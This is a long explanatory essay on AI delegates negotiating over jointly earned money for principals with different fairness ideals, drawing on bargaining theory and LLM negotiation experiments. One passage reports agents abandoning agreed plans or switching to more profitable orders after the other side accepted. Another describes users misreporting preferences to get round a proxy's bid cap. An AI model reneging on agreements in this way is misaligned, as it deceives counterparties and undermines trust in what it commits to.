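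Agents sometimes split the difference between their offers instead. In Project Deal, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.5 asked $75 for a folding bicycle, a buyer offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Splitting the difference takes no account of who contributed what, and it rewards extreme opening claims. If Anna's delegate demands $800 and Ben's offers her $250, she gets $525, but she would get only $375 if her delegate opened at $500. A delegate with this habit could produce deals that neither principal's idea of fairness supports.

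The shared-supply game also shows what happened when the agents' combined orders were too large. The researchers varied how much the agents' goals conflicted by changing the ratio of the best possible joint reward to the total the two could earn if each had the supply to itself. At a ratio of 0.5, the agents could together earn at most half of that total. For comparison, Anna and Ben have $1,000 to meet claims of $1,550, a ratio of about 0.65.

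| Pair of models | Orders exceeded supply, ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 22.7% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 38.8% | 32.5% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 16.9% | 7.5% |

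Failures rose from 6.9 percent of all rounds at a ratio of 1 to 24.7 percent at 0.5, as the conflict increased. These failures differ from deadlock over fairness because the agents earned more only by completing projects and had no claims based on past work. They also occurred when the goals were fully compatible.

Many of the failures followed apparent agreement. According to a language model's classification of the transcripts, an agent had abandoned an agreed plan in 41.7 percent of the rounds where orders exceeded supply. Some agents seemed to forget a split they had proposed, and others switched to a more profitable order after the other side had accepted. In the human bargaining experiments, accepted offers were binding, so this could not happen. A delegate that can sign contracts would also avoid it, provided it signs what it has just agreed to.

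Communication prevented many failures. At a ratio of 0.5, agents exceeded the supply in about 78 percent of rounds when they could not exchange messages, compared with about 30 percent when the same pairings could. The agents rarely took turns earning more, although this would have been a simple way to share the benefits over four rounds. The higher reward switched between agents in only 16.3 percent of consecutive rounds with the same projects.

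### Reacting to how an offer sounds

Whether an agent accepts a division may also depend on how the other side presents it. In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Binkyte (2025) had language-model agents negotiate over resources divided 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3, and varied whether the proposer was respectful or dismissive, whether it gave a reason, and whether the task was collaborative or competitive.

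Tone and the quality of the explanation significantly affected whether agents accepted the same division. The relative importance of politeness and explanation depended on the setting. Binkyte calls the experiment a pilot study and treats the results as evidence of how the agents behave, without assuming that they feel unfairly treated.

In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, tone has no effect on whether a party accepts an offer, because acceptance depends only on the party's share, claim and β. If Ben would accept $450, his delegate should accept it whether Anna's delegate explains the offer politely or dismisses Ben's contribution. A delegate whose answer changes with the tone has added a condition of its own. Some principals would want that condition, since people also object to disrespect, but a delegate that had learned only Ben's ideal and β would have no evidence that he was one of them.

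## Whether copying fairness views makes deadlock more or less likely

Delegates that copy their principals' fairness views are more likely to have no possible deal than delegates that want only money or share one built-in norm. Copying hardly changes how often a deal is possible compared with principals who bargain in person or delegates that know only a price limit, though it can change how often the two sides reach one. The result also depends on what a delegate copies, because one that treats Anna's ideal as a fixed limit will refuse deals that she would accept.

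### Compared with delegates that want only money

A delegate that wants only money prefers any amount to nothing, so two such delegates can always find a deal they both accept. A faithful copy of Anna or Ben has a lowest acceptable share above zero if its principal puts any weight on fairness. Copying fairness views can therefore only shrink the set of divisions that both delegates would accept. In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, about 6 percent of random pairs in Anna's and Ben's positions would have no division they both accept, and this would rise to 32 percent if everyone held the fairness ideal that favored them.

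But delegates can also miss a deal that exists. If they want only money, any division of the $1,000 is possible and they have no reason to settle on one rather than another. Copying their principals' fairness views can help. Copies of two libertarians, for example, both regard $250 as right for Anna, and the more weight they put on fairness, the fewer other divisions they will consider. In about two-thirds of random pairs, the two claims add up to no more than $1,000.

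Copying lowers the failure rate only if it prevents more failures in these pairs than it causes in the rest. Suppose delegates that want only money fail to agree in a fraction t of negotiations. Suppose also that copies with compatible claims never fail, which is generous to copying, and that copies with incompatible claims fail at the rate t when a deal is possible. If i is the share of pairs with incompatible claims and n the share with no possible deal, copies fail at the rate n + (i − n)t. This is lower than t only if

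t > n / (1 − i + n)

| Dispute | Principals' ideals | Incompatible claims (i) | No possible deal (n) | Copying helps if t is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | Unrelated to position | 32% | 6% | 8% |
| Anna and Ben | Always favor their holder | 100% | 32% | never |
| Norwegian experiment's mix of cases | Unrelated to position | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Norwegian experiment's mix of cases | Always favor their holder | 77% | 6% | 21% |

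Recent language models rarely fail to agree when they bargain for profit. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that nine models failed to agree in 1.1 percent of 9,840 negotiations between buyers and sellers. In the AgenticPay negotiations by Liu and colleagues, time ran out in 0.6 to 8.2 percent of cases, depending on the model. With failure rates this low to begin with, copying fairness views would probably cause more deadlock in a dispute as unequal as Anna and Ben's. In milder disputes between people with unbiased views, copying might make no difference or reduce deadlock slightly.

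A shared ideal could also save time. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a game-theoretic benchmark of 1.25. Under the paper's assumed waiting costs, the delay destroyed 21 to 34 percent of the available value.

The low failure rates may not last. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that leading models routinely gave up contested positions after limited resistance. They attribute this to training that rewards agreeable behavior. After they trained a small model to get more for its principal, 78 percent of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3 percent. If tougher delegates fail to reach a deal more often, a shared idea of fairness will become more useful.

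Delegates that pursue only money also make deals that their principals would have refused. Given the Norwegian estimates of ideals and weights, if the delegates split the $1,000 equally, at least one principal would prefer no deal in about 24 percent of random pairs. In about three-quarters of these pairs, both principals would have accepted some other division.

### Compared with delegates that share a built-in norm

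If both delegates divide jointly earned money by the same rule, whatever their principals think, and apply it to the same facts, their claims add up to exactly the whole. By Proposition 2, a deal then exists at any weight on fairness. Delegates that copy principals with different ideals have no guarantee that a deal exists. A shared rule is therefore better than copying if avoiding deadlock is all that matters.

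However, delegates from different companies may not share a norm. When the same model played both sides in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers received on average 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. These agents were bargaining for profit, not acting on ideas of fairness. But if their habits were norms, a Qwen buyer would claim 70 percent and an OpenAI seller 60 percent. Their claims would total 130 percent, the same excess as between a liberal egalitarian Anna and a strict egalitarian Ben. An OpenAI buyer and a Qwen seller would together claim only 70 percent.

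Agents that follow a shared norm also disregard their principals' own views of fairness. The next table shows how often at least one principal would prefer no deal to the division the norm requires. It uses the Norwegian estimates and leaves out objections to getting too much.

| Built-in norm | Anna | Ben | At least one principal would prefer no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | $500 | $500 | 24% |
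| Liberal egalitarian | $800 | $200 | 37% |
| Libertarian | $250 | $750 | 47% |

The advantage over copying therefore disappears if principals can veto a deal and the delegates offer only what the norm requires. Between 24 and 47 percent of negotiations would then fail, whereas copies have no possible deal in about 6 percent. An equal split does best because it is between the other two divisions, so nobody's claim is very far from it.

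### Compared with principals who bargain in person

A delegate that copies its principal's claim and weight exactly will accept and refuse the same divisions as the principal would. When both sides use such delegates, a deal is possible in the same cases as when the principals bargain themselves, so copying can change the failure rate only by changing how the two sides bargain.

In practice, a delegate will probably learn an ideal that its principal stated earlier, and people often claim something else when they bargain. If Anna and Ben behaved like the students in Bochum, they would claim about $380 and $750. If people sincerely believed in these claims, about 5 percent of random pairs would have no possible deal. For copies of people's stated ideals, the figure would be about 6 percent, but the weights are too uncertain to tell the two apart. Nearly every pair bargaining in person would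 disagree by a modest amount, whereas two-thirds of the pairs of copies would have compatible claims and 7 percent would have the extreme claims of $800 and $750.

Delegates also do not get angry or tired. Suppose Anna claims $800, Ben claims $750 and both have β = 6, which leaves them $21 to bargain over. If insults during the talks raise both weights to 8, their limits add up to $40 more than the amount available. Copies that kept the original weights could still make a deal. But fatigue can help people agree, as it may have in the long negotiations in Birkeland's experiment. If both principals start at β = 8 and soften to 6, they reach a deal in person that copies still at 8 could not.

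*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier research in which people could easily exploit language models by being persistent. A delegate might therefore start with its principal's limit and then give way under pressure. This would reduce deadlock, but only because the delegate had stopped following its principal's view of fairness.

Gago (2020), in *Confrontation Costs in Negotiations*, found that a significant proportion of people in a laboratory avoided bargaining even when it would have paid them more. Avoidance was 50 percent higher face to face than electronically. A delegate could spare its principal the discomfort of confrontation, and some of the disputes it took on would end in deals that would not otherwise have happened.

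In experiments with human representatives, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, found substantially more inefficiency when agents bargained than when principals did. They suggest this could explain why bargaining works well in laboratories but often breaks down in the real world, where representatives usually negotiate.

The AI delegates in *Choose Your Agent* did better than people, but they were not copying anyone's views. In the study, 243 people played the chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues with access to an AI advisor, coach or delegate. Only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. The advisor and coach used the same underlying model, but people often changed or ignored their suggestions and traded as they would have without help. A delegate that copied those habits might lose some of the advantage. The experiment does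 not test disputes like Anna and Ben's, because the chips had no history that could give anyone a special claim to them.

### Compared with delegates that know only a price limit

A principal could tell a delegate the lowest amount to accept and let it bargain for as much money as possible. If that amount is the principal's true limit, the delegate refuses the same offers that a faithful copy would refuse as too low. The principals' ideas of fairness then still rule out a deal for the same 6 percent of random pairs, even though neither delegate was told about them.

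Delegates that know only their principals' limits may, however, divide the money differently than faithful copies would. If Anna and Ben claim $800 and $750 and both have β = 4, their limits are $461 and $424. Splitting the remaining $115 equally would give Anna $518, the same amount she gets from faithful copies under the Nash bargaining solution. But if Anna and Ben are both liberal egalitarians with β = 8, the equal split gives her $724, while faithful copies would agree on $766, which is closer to the $800 that both principals think she deserves.

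Copying should help most with agreements of this second kind. If Anna's and Ben's delegates are given only price limits, they have $367 to haggle over and no sign that both principals favor the same division. Each delegate may take the other's demands for bluffing. Delegates given their principals' reasons could propose the $800 division and explain it.

A price limit works only if the principal states it honestly and the delegate respects it. In the example with β = 4, a deal becomes impossible if each principal adds a $60 safety margin to the limit. Less capable models may instead break the limit, which prevents deadlock but harms the principal it was meant to protect. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest.

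A principal also has to work out a new limit for each dispute. A delegate that has learned an ideal and a weight can calculate a limit for a case its principal has never considered, although it may get it wrong.

### What the delegate copies

The next table shows how often Anna's and Ben's delegates would have no possible deal, depending on what they copy from their principals. If spectator judgments are free of self-serving bias, delegates that learn from them will have results closer to the first column. Delegates that learn from what their principals claim as stakeholders will have results closer to the second.

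| What the delegates take over | Unbiased views | Fully self-serving views |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because both want only money | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing, because both apply the same built-in norm | 0% | 0% |
| Only the lowest acceptable amount | 6% | 32% |
| The ideal and the weight on fairness | 6% | 32% |
| The ideal and the weight, but one side treats its claim as a fixed limit | 17% | 69% |
| The ideal alone, with both sides treating their claims as fixed limits | 32% | 100% |

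Leaving out the weight raises the deadlock rate from 6 to 32 percent, as much as full self-serving bias does. When both delegates refuse to go below their claims, every incompatible pair deadlocks, including pairs whose principals would have been willing to compromise. If only one delegate refuses, the rate still nearly triples, because the other side can then make a deal only by accepting its opponent's idea of a fair division.

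Fixed limits also turn small disagreements into deadlock. Two liberal egalitarians who apply their ideal by different rules would almost always have a deal both could accept, but two delegates with fixed limits would not. If most people hold intermediate views, nearly half of all pairs might fail to agree, many of them over a few dollars.

A designer could make this mistake without noticing, because it is easier to learn what a person thinks is fair than how much they care about getting it. If a delegate knows that Anna thinks $800 is fair, but not what she would give up to get it, it has to guess when to compromise. Some agents already present their principals' flexible wishes as firm limits, although these agents may concede later.

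Learning from spectator judgments may remove the bias, but it does not make people agree. The 6 percent in the table consists entirely of pairs who sincerely disagree over principle. People may also reject a delegate trained this way. If Ben applies liberal egalitarian principles when he judges strangers, his delegate will claim $200 for him, and he may replace it with one that claims $750.

### Agents with ethical frameworks in a hospital dispute

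*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes close to testing what happens when agents bring ethical views to a negotiation. In 600 three-round debates, two language-model agents discussed how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight imaginary patients. The models were Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

One agent received documents about one of six ethical frameworks: utilitarian, egalitarian, Rawlsian, prioritarian, libertarian or care ethics. A Rawlsian gives priority to whoever is worst off, and a prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged people. The other agent had either no framework or instructions to favor certain demographic groups over patients with greater medical need.

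The researchers scored each agent's allocation on several measures. One was the share of needs met for the patient who got the least.

| Debate | Rawlsian agent's score | Other agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Other agent had no framework | 0.668 | 0.371 |
| Other agent was biased | 0.593 | 0.061 |

The Rawlsian agent scored lower when it faced a biased opponent, and the two agents remained far apart. Chaki and colleagues argue that debate partly moderated the biased agents and led to joint allocations fairer than either agent would have reached alone. But the published scores are for the final allocations that each agent submitted separately, so they do not show that the agents agreed on a joint one.

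The study also suggests that copying an ideal from documents can be unreliable. Against an opponent with no framework, the prioritarian agent met 74.3% of the worst-off patient's needs, more than the Rawlsian agent did. It also achieved higher expected survival, the utilitarian measure, than the utilitarian agent. Chaki and colleagues think the models may have a built-in leaning toward prioritarian views. That would pull copies of different people toward the same norm, which could reduce deadlock but make the copies less faithful.

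But some of the measures are questionable. The libertarian one gives higher scores to allocations that meet a similar share of each patient's needs, which reflects equality more than libertarianism.

The study cannot show how often conflicting ideals cause deadlock. Only one agent in each debate had an ethical framework, so no debate tested a conflict between two frameworks. The agents could not walk away, and they lost nothing if they still disagreed at the end. They were also dividing resources among patients, not claiming money that their principals had earned. A direct test would assign each agent its principal's view of fairness, require both agents to sign the same division, and give them nothing if they failed to agree.

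### Why principals may not want a faithful copy

Anna can gain from a delegate that is more stubborn than she is, because an agent that will refuse a deal she would take can force the other side to concede. By Propositions 3 and 5, a larger claim or a heavier weight on fairness can win a larger share, as long as a deal remains possible. The economist Thomas Schelling described the general idea in 1960. *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) quotes his remark that "it may also be rational for a rational player to select irrational agents."

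Suppose Anna claims $800, Ben claims $750 and both have β = 4. Each can send a faithful copy or a tougher delegate with β = 8. The delegates reach the Nash bargaining solution if a deal is possible.

| | Ben sends a faithful copy | Ben sends a tougher delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Anna sends a faithful copy | Anna $518, Ben $482 | Anna $480, Ben $520 |
| Anna sends a tougher delegate | Anna $558, Ben $442 | No deal |

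Anna and Ben each do better with a tougher delegate if the other sends a faithful copy, so two faithful copies are not a stable outcome when people can choose freely. If one principal visibly commits to a tougher delegate first, the other does best to send a faithful copy, and they make a deal.

The danger arises when Anna and Ben choose their delegates at the same time. There is then an equilibrium in which each picks the tougher delegate just often enough that the other gains nothing by changing strategy. If they care only about their own money, each picks the tougher delegate about 8 percent of the time, and fewer than 1 percent of negotiations end in deadlock. But if they judge the outcomes by their own β of 4, each picks the tougher delegate more than 60 percent of the time, and about 40 percent of negotiations end in deadlock. Anna then takes the risk because she regards $480 as so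 unfair that it is only slightly better than nothing. This game has only two kinds of delegate, but it suggests that strategic choice is most dangerous among people who care about fairness.

People can also do this without a different delegate, by lying to the one they have. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that the most a person can gain by misdescribing themselves to an AI proxy equals the proxy's "within-range regret." This is the difference between the best result the person could get through the proxy and the result they would get by describing themselves honestly. If Anna's delegate is a faithful copy with β = 4, an honest Ben gets $482. By claiming a β of nearly 12, he could get almost $539. His delegate's regret is therefore about $57, which gives Ben a reason to lie about his views even though the delegate represents them faithfully.

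Limits on what a proxy may do can add to the problem. In one of Dube's examples, the best bid in an auction is half the user's true value, but a rule caps bids at 40 percent of the value the user reports. The user gets around the cap by reporting 1.25 times the true value. Similarly, if a designer cut every fairness claim by a fifth, principals could learn to inflate theirs. Dube tested models from five providers under a cap and found that honest reports left money unclaimed on every one, while inflated reports recovered it. The tests do not show whether ordinary users would discover such tricks.

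*When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides evidence that principals can gain by giving an agent different preferences from their own. In its experiment, a company could tell its agent to act as though delay cost the company more or less than it really did. The patience written into the prompts explained 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the two sides shared the gains. The best patience setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. Principals could come to adjust the weight an agent puts on fairness in the same way.

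Human agents can have similar incentives. *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining* (Kirstein, 2024) shows that, in theory, the best contract to offer a negotiator pays a small share of any deal and a high reward for failing to reach one. The negotiator then has less to lose from walking away and can demand more.

A tough delegate helps only if the other side knows it is tough. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested this in an ultimatum game. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, even though they didn't use it to commit to a position. Responders got less when they used a delegate that the proposer could not observe, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a low offer. If Anna's delegate assumes that AI agents readily concede, it may make low offers that Ben's secretly stubborn delegate refuses.

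Other experiments give less reason to expect everyone to choose tough delegates. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) found that proposers who had to hire an agent made significantly higher offers than those who bargained for themselves. They conclude that the results of delegation can depend on the agents' contracts and on the responder's power to refuse. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let responders commit to rejecting offers before the bargaining began. Responders took advantage of this, but less than theory predicts.

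In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms could pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales, which would make the managers more aggressive. Theory predicts that owners will add the bonus, but they rarely did. Leaving it out was sensible, given how the managers behaved when only one of them had a bonus.

Some principals may prefer a delegate that is more cooperative than they are. *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (1997) tested the idea that people in a legal dispute can show good faith by hiring lawyers with a reputation for cooperation. In the experiment, principals who could choose cooperative agents under clear rules sustained more cooperation than they could on their own. For this to work for Anna and Ben, each would need to see which delegate the other had chosen and know that neither could switch to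 a tougher one.

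## How agents with different fairness ideals can still reach a deal

If delegates treat their principals' claims as fixed limits, about 32 percent of random pairs in Anna's and Ben's positions deadlock. Only 6 percent of pairs have no division that both principals prefer to getting nothing, so most of these deadlocks are avoidable. Delegates could accept more than one norm, sometimes accept unfair offers, bargain over the rule before the money, or use a mediator. But the other side can often take advantage of a delegate that is known to be flexible.

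### Agents trained on different norms

Stastny and colleagues appear to have run the first direct experiment on this problem. They use the term normative disagreement for agents that were trained separately to maximise inconsistent welfare functions. A welfare function is a formula that scores an outcome for the group as a whole. In their simplest game, two players each choose B or S, round after round, and earn these payoffs:

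| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian function favours B, which has the larger total, and the egalitarian function favours S, which is better for the player who gets least. A third function multiplies the payoffs, as the Nash bargaining solution does. It favours tossing a coin between the two outcomes, because the average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either outcome alone. Neither player can gain by choosing differently from the other, so failures in this game come from disagreement, not cheating.

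In the second game, coins appear on a grid. Two agents must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one gains more from it than the other. Each agent can also collect disagreement coins of its own colour by itself. Under the utilitarian norm, the agents collect every cooperation coin. A norm that penalises inequality lets the agent that gains less take a disagreement coin from time to time.

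The researchers trained agents with two methods. The first, a form of tit-for-tat, taught an agent to maximise a given welfare function and to punish a partner that defected. The second made agents account for how their behaviour would affect their partner's learning, without giving them an explicit welfare function. The researchers then paired agents with their training partners and with agents from other training runs. They scored each pair by whichever welfare function gave its result the highest score, so a pair could do well under any of the norms.

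Separately trained agents usually cooperated in two comparison games that had only one obvious way to cooperate. In the games with several ways to cooperate, agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse with a new partner than with their training partner, and agents with different welfare functions did much worse. In the coin game, some tit-for-tat agents punished the other agent for following its own norm, which they mistook for cheating.

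These agents were small programs that could communicate only through their moves. They also knew each other's rewards, which real delegates usually would not. The second training method produced mostly egalitarian behaviour in the coin game, so the contrast between norms in that game comes mainly from the tit-for-tat agents.

### Accepting more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one, and called these agents norm-adaptive. When a norm-adaptive agent sees that its partner is following a different norm, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that fits no norm. The next table gives the scores in the coin game, where 1 is the best possible.

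| First agent accepts | Second agent: utilitarian only | Second agent: inequality-averse only | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When two agents each held a single, different norm, they failed in one arrangement, scoring 0.12, but scored 0.92 after swapping norms. This is probably because only one of them wants compensation for gaining less, and they clash if its partner's norm does not allow any. After the swap, neither asks for more than the other would grant, just as Anna's and Ben's claims conflict in only one of the two arrangements. In the simpler game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of norms did not overlap.

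Searching for a shared norm takes time. If two agents each pick at random from the same two norms, and pick again after each round in which their choices don't match, they lose one round on average. With ten norms they would lose nine. Stastny and colleagues suggest favouring the norms that the other side is most likely to follow.

Anna's and Ben's delegates could each accept any of the three ideals that gives their principal enough. If both principals have β = 4, Anna's lowest acceptable amount is $461, so her delegate can accept the liberal egalitarian or the strict egalitarian division. Ben's is $424, so his delegate can accept the libertarian or the strict egalitarian division. Both can therefore accept the strict egalitarian division, which is an equal split. If we apply the Norwegian estimates of ideals and weights, and leave out objections to getting too much, about 9 percent of random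 pairs would have no ideal that both delegates could accept. That is close to the 6 percent with no possible deal, and far below the 32 percent that deadlock over fixed claims. If everyone's views were self-serving, 41 percent of pairs would have no such ideal, while 32 percent would have no possible deal and 100 percent would deadlock over fixed claims.

Flexibility has a cost, however. An agent that accepts both norms always ends up on the inequality-averse norm when its partner accepts nothing else. In the simple game, a flexible player 1 then gets 2 instead of 4. Suppose two principals can each choose a flexible delegate or one that accepts only the norm its principal prefers. Ignoring the rounds lost to searching, they earn:

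| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 rigid | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A principal gains by sending a rigid delegate if the other principal's delegate is flexible, as with the tougher delegates Anna and Ben might send. If both principals choose at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each sends a rigid delegate a third of the time, so in one pair in nine both delegates are rigid and bargaining fails.

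Stastny and colleagues prove that better design cannot remove this problem entirely. Suppose nobody can gain by breaking a norm while everyone else follows it. Then an agent with a different norm can do no better against the first norm's followers than it would by following that norm too. So when two agents hold different norms of this kind, each can get at most the worse of the two payoffs the norms would give it. In the simple game, that is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. An agent that reliably does better than this against many partners must be exploitable by some of them.

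This method can work even if only one side is flexible. If one delegate accepts only a single norm, adding norms to the other's set makes neither side worse off, apart from any rounds lost to searching. Each delegate must be able to recognise which norm the other is following, though delegates that can talk could simply tell each other. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that language-model negotiators make commitments to each other based on values, without revealing their utility functions or source code. It leaves open how to guarantee that such commitments lead to cooperation and how to check that a negotiator is honest.

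Even when a deal is possible, rigidity can delay it. In *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, Dekel (1990) analyses a two-period model and concludes that bargaining through agents with restricted flexibility can create costly delays.

### Language models in similar games

No one seems to have run this experiment with separately trained language-model agents that hold different norms. The closest results come from games in which two players want to match each other's choice but prefer different options. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round, whereas human players typically take turns getting their way. Prompting the model to reason about the other player significantly improved coordination and made people more likely to think they were playing with a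 human.

GPT-4 is an old model, and other models have coordinated more readily. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), language-model agents mostly managed to make the same choice, but coordination fell sharply when their instructions gave them a selfish personality. Instructions can therefore make agents too rigid to reach a deal, but they can also make agents more flexible. *Sharing the Road* (2026) had agents bargain over road space on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles in 135 trials, and some of the negotiations ended in deadlock. The paper suggests that fairness-oriented goals may make agents more accommodating, and finds that when only one side has such a goal, the effect depends on which side has it.

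None of these experiments separates a commitment to fairness from a preference for one's own payoff. Chaki and colleagues describe a more relevant study, in which Anantaprayoon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to negotiate over moral dilemmas. But both negotiators were copies of the same model and pursued the same objective, so the setup resembles the easy case in Stastny and colleagues' work, where agents were paired with their training partners.

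### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

A delegate that accepts every unfair offer invites more of them, but refusing them all can prevent a deal over a difference of one dollar. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes that an agent accept less than it considers its fair share only if the other side also gets less than the agent considers fair for that side. Suppose two agents get 8 each if they fail to reach a deal. The first thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. If the first agent accepts 11 and 13, it rewards the second for having an idea of fairness that favors itself. If they settle on 10 and 11 instead, the second agent gets less than the 12 it could have had, so it gains nothing by claiming more.

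The post does not say how to reach such a result when the only choices are to accept or refuse. An article on the website Arbital, *ultimatum game*, describes Yudkowsky's informal suggestion to accept unfair offers with a set probability. Suppose a delegate thinks that a fair split of $100 is $50 each, and the other side proposes to keep $60. The delegate accepts with a probability just under 50/60, or 83 percent. On average, the proposer then gets slightly less than the $50 it would have got by proposing an equal split.

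In general, if the delegate thinks the proposer deserves f and the proposer asks for k, it accepts with a probability just under f/k. The average loss grows with the gap between their ideas of fairness:

| Proposer asks to keep | Chance of acceptance, just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | certain to accept | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| $55 | 91% | $50 | $41 | $9 |
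| $60 | 83% | $50 | $33 | $17 |
| $70 | 71% | $50 | $21 | $29 |
| $80 | 63% | $50 | $13 | $38 |
| $90 | 56% | $50 | $6 | $44 |

The responder bears almost all of the loss, but a proposer who understands the rule has no reason to ask for more than the responder considers fair.

If the proposer sincerely disagrees and proposes its own ideal anyway, the chance of deadlock is the excess of the two claims divided by what the proposer asks to keep. For Anna and Ben, this gives high rates:

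| Anna's claim | Ben's claim | Deadlock if Ben proposes | Deadlock if Anna proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 (liberal egalitarian) | $750 (libertarian) | 73% | 69% |
| $800 (liberal egalitarian) | $500 (strict egalitarian) | 60% | 38% |
| $500 (strict egalitarian) | $750 (libertarian) | 33% | 50% |

If agents faithfully copied randomly chosen principals, they would have no possible deal in only 32, 16 and 13 percent of these cases. The rule therefore works better for small disagreements, and for deterring exaggeration, than for disputes between sincere people with very different ideals.

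One delegate can use the rule even if the other doesn't, but the other side has to know about the rule and believe the delegate will follow it. The delegate must also be willing to walk away for good. If the proposer can repeat a refused $40 offer once, the chance of acceptance over the two attempts is 97 percent, and the proposer averages more than $58. Yudkowsky notes a similar problem with smaller deals, which don't deter the other side if it can make up the difference by trading with someone else. Many principals would probably object if their delegate randomly turned down money they would have accepted.

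Delegates that accept low offers too readily give proposers a reason to make such offers to everyone. If a delegate accepts $3 out of $10 with a probability of 70 percent, a proposer averages $4.90 by offering it that amount, less than the fair $5. But if more than one in 14 responders accepts such offers 90 percent of the time, and the rest 70 percent, offering everyone $3 becomes more profitable than offering $5. The language models that Qian and colleagues tested accepted most offers. In a population with many such agents, a delegate would need to refuse low offers more often than the basic rule requires. People already refuse more often than that. In a study that *ultimatum game* cites, they accepted $3 out of $10 only 45 percent of the time, while the rule allows 71 percent.

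### Leaving some of the money undivided

Stuart Armstrong, responding to Yudkowsky's post, suggested replacing the gamble with a guaranteed result in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. Ben thinks Anna deserves $250 and Anna thinks Ben deserves $200, so they receive those amounts and give up the other $550. Neither can gain by claiming more, because a party's claim determines only what the other gets. For the same reason, nothing stops a party from lowering the other's share out of spite, or from threatening to.

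*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) develops a version with a penalty. Each side has a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, and the agents choose the best outcome in both sets. In one example, two players could get 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit a player falls short of 1.1, it reduces what it will allow the other by 0.1. They end up with about 0.77 each. With the same penalty, Anna would get $189 and Ben $139, so about two-thirds of the money would go to waste.

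Both sides have to agree to these procedures and be unable to change their minds later, because once the $550 is set aside, both would like to share it. If they expect to share it later, they lose the incentive to make honest claims.

Another approach is meant only to rule out the worst failures. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents whose commitments can depend on each other's programs. Under certain assumptions, the agents have reason to renegotiate a failed outcome so that each does at least as well as in the efficient deal it likes least. One of the arguments has a gap, and a proposed repair remains tentative. Even if the repair holds, the guarantee would not help Anna and Ben, because the efficient division that Anna likes least gives her none of the $1,000, which is no better than no deal. The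 approach could help if failure led to something worse than no deal, such as an expensive lawsuit.

### Bargaining over the rule

Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents could deliberate about which principles to use. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) had already studied a formal way to settle a dispute over rules. Each party names a bargaining rule and demands the share that rule gives it. If the demands are incompatible, the procedure removes every outcome that gives a party more than it just demanded. The parties then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes and repeat the process.

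Suppose a contract limits Anna to at most $500 of the $1,000, Ben can receive any amount, and both care only about money. Anna names the Nash bargaining solution, which gives them $500 each. Ben names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives Anna $333 and Ben $667, so that each gets two-thirds of the most they could receive.

| Stage | Most Ben could get | Anna demands (Nash) | Ben demands (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
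|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $500 | $667 |
| 2 | $667 | $500 | $571 |
| 3 | $571 | $500 | $533 |
| 4 | $533 | $500 | $516 |

Ben's rule depends on the most he could get, so each of his demands lowers the next, and they approach $500. The Nash solution does not change when the procedure removes other outcomes. If both had named the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they would have agreed at once on $333 and $667, but Anna could have done better by naming the Nash solution instead.

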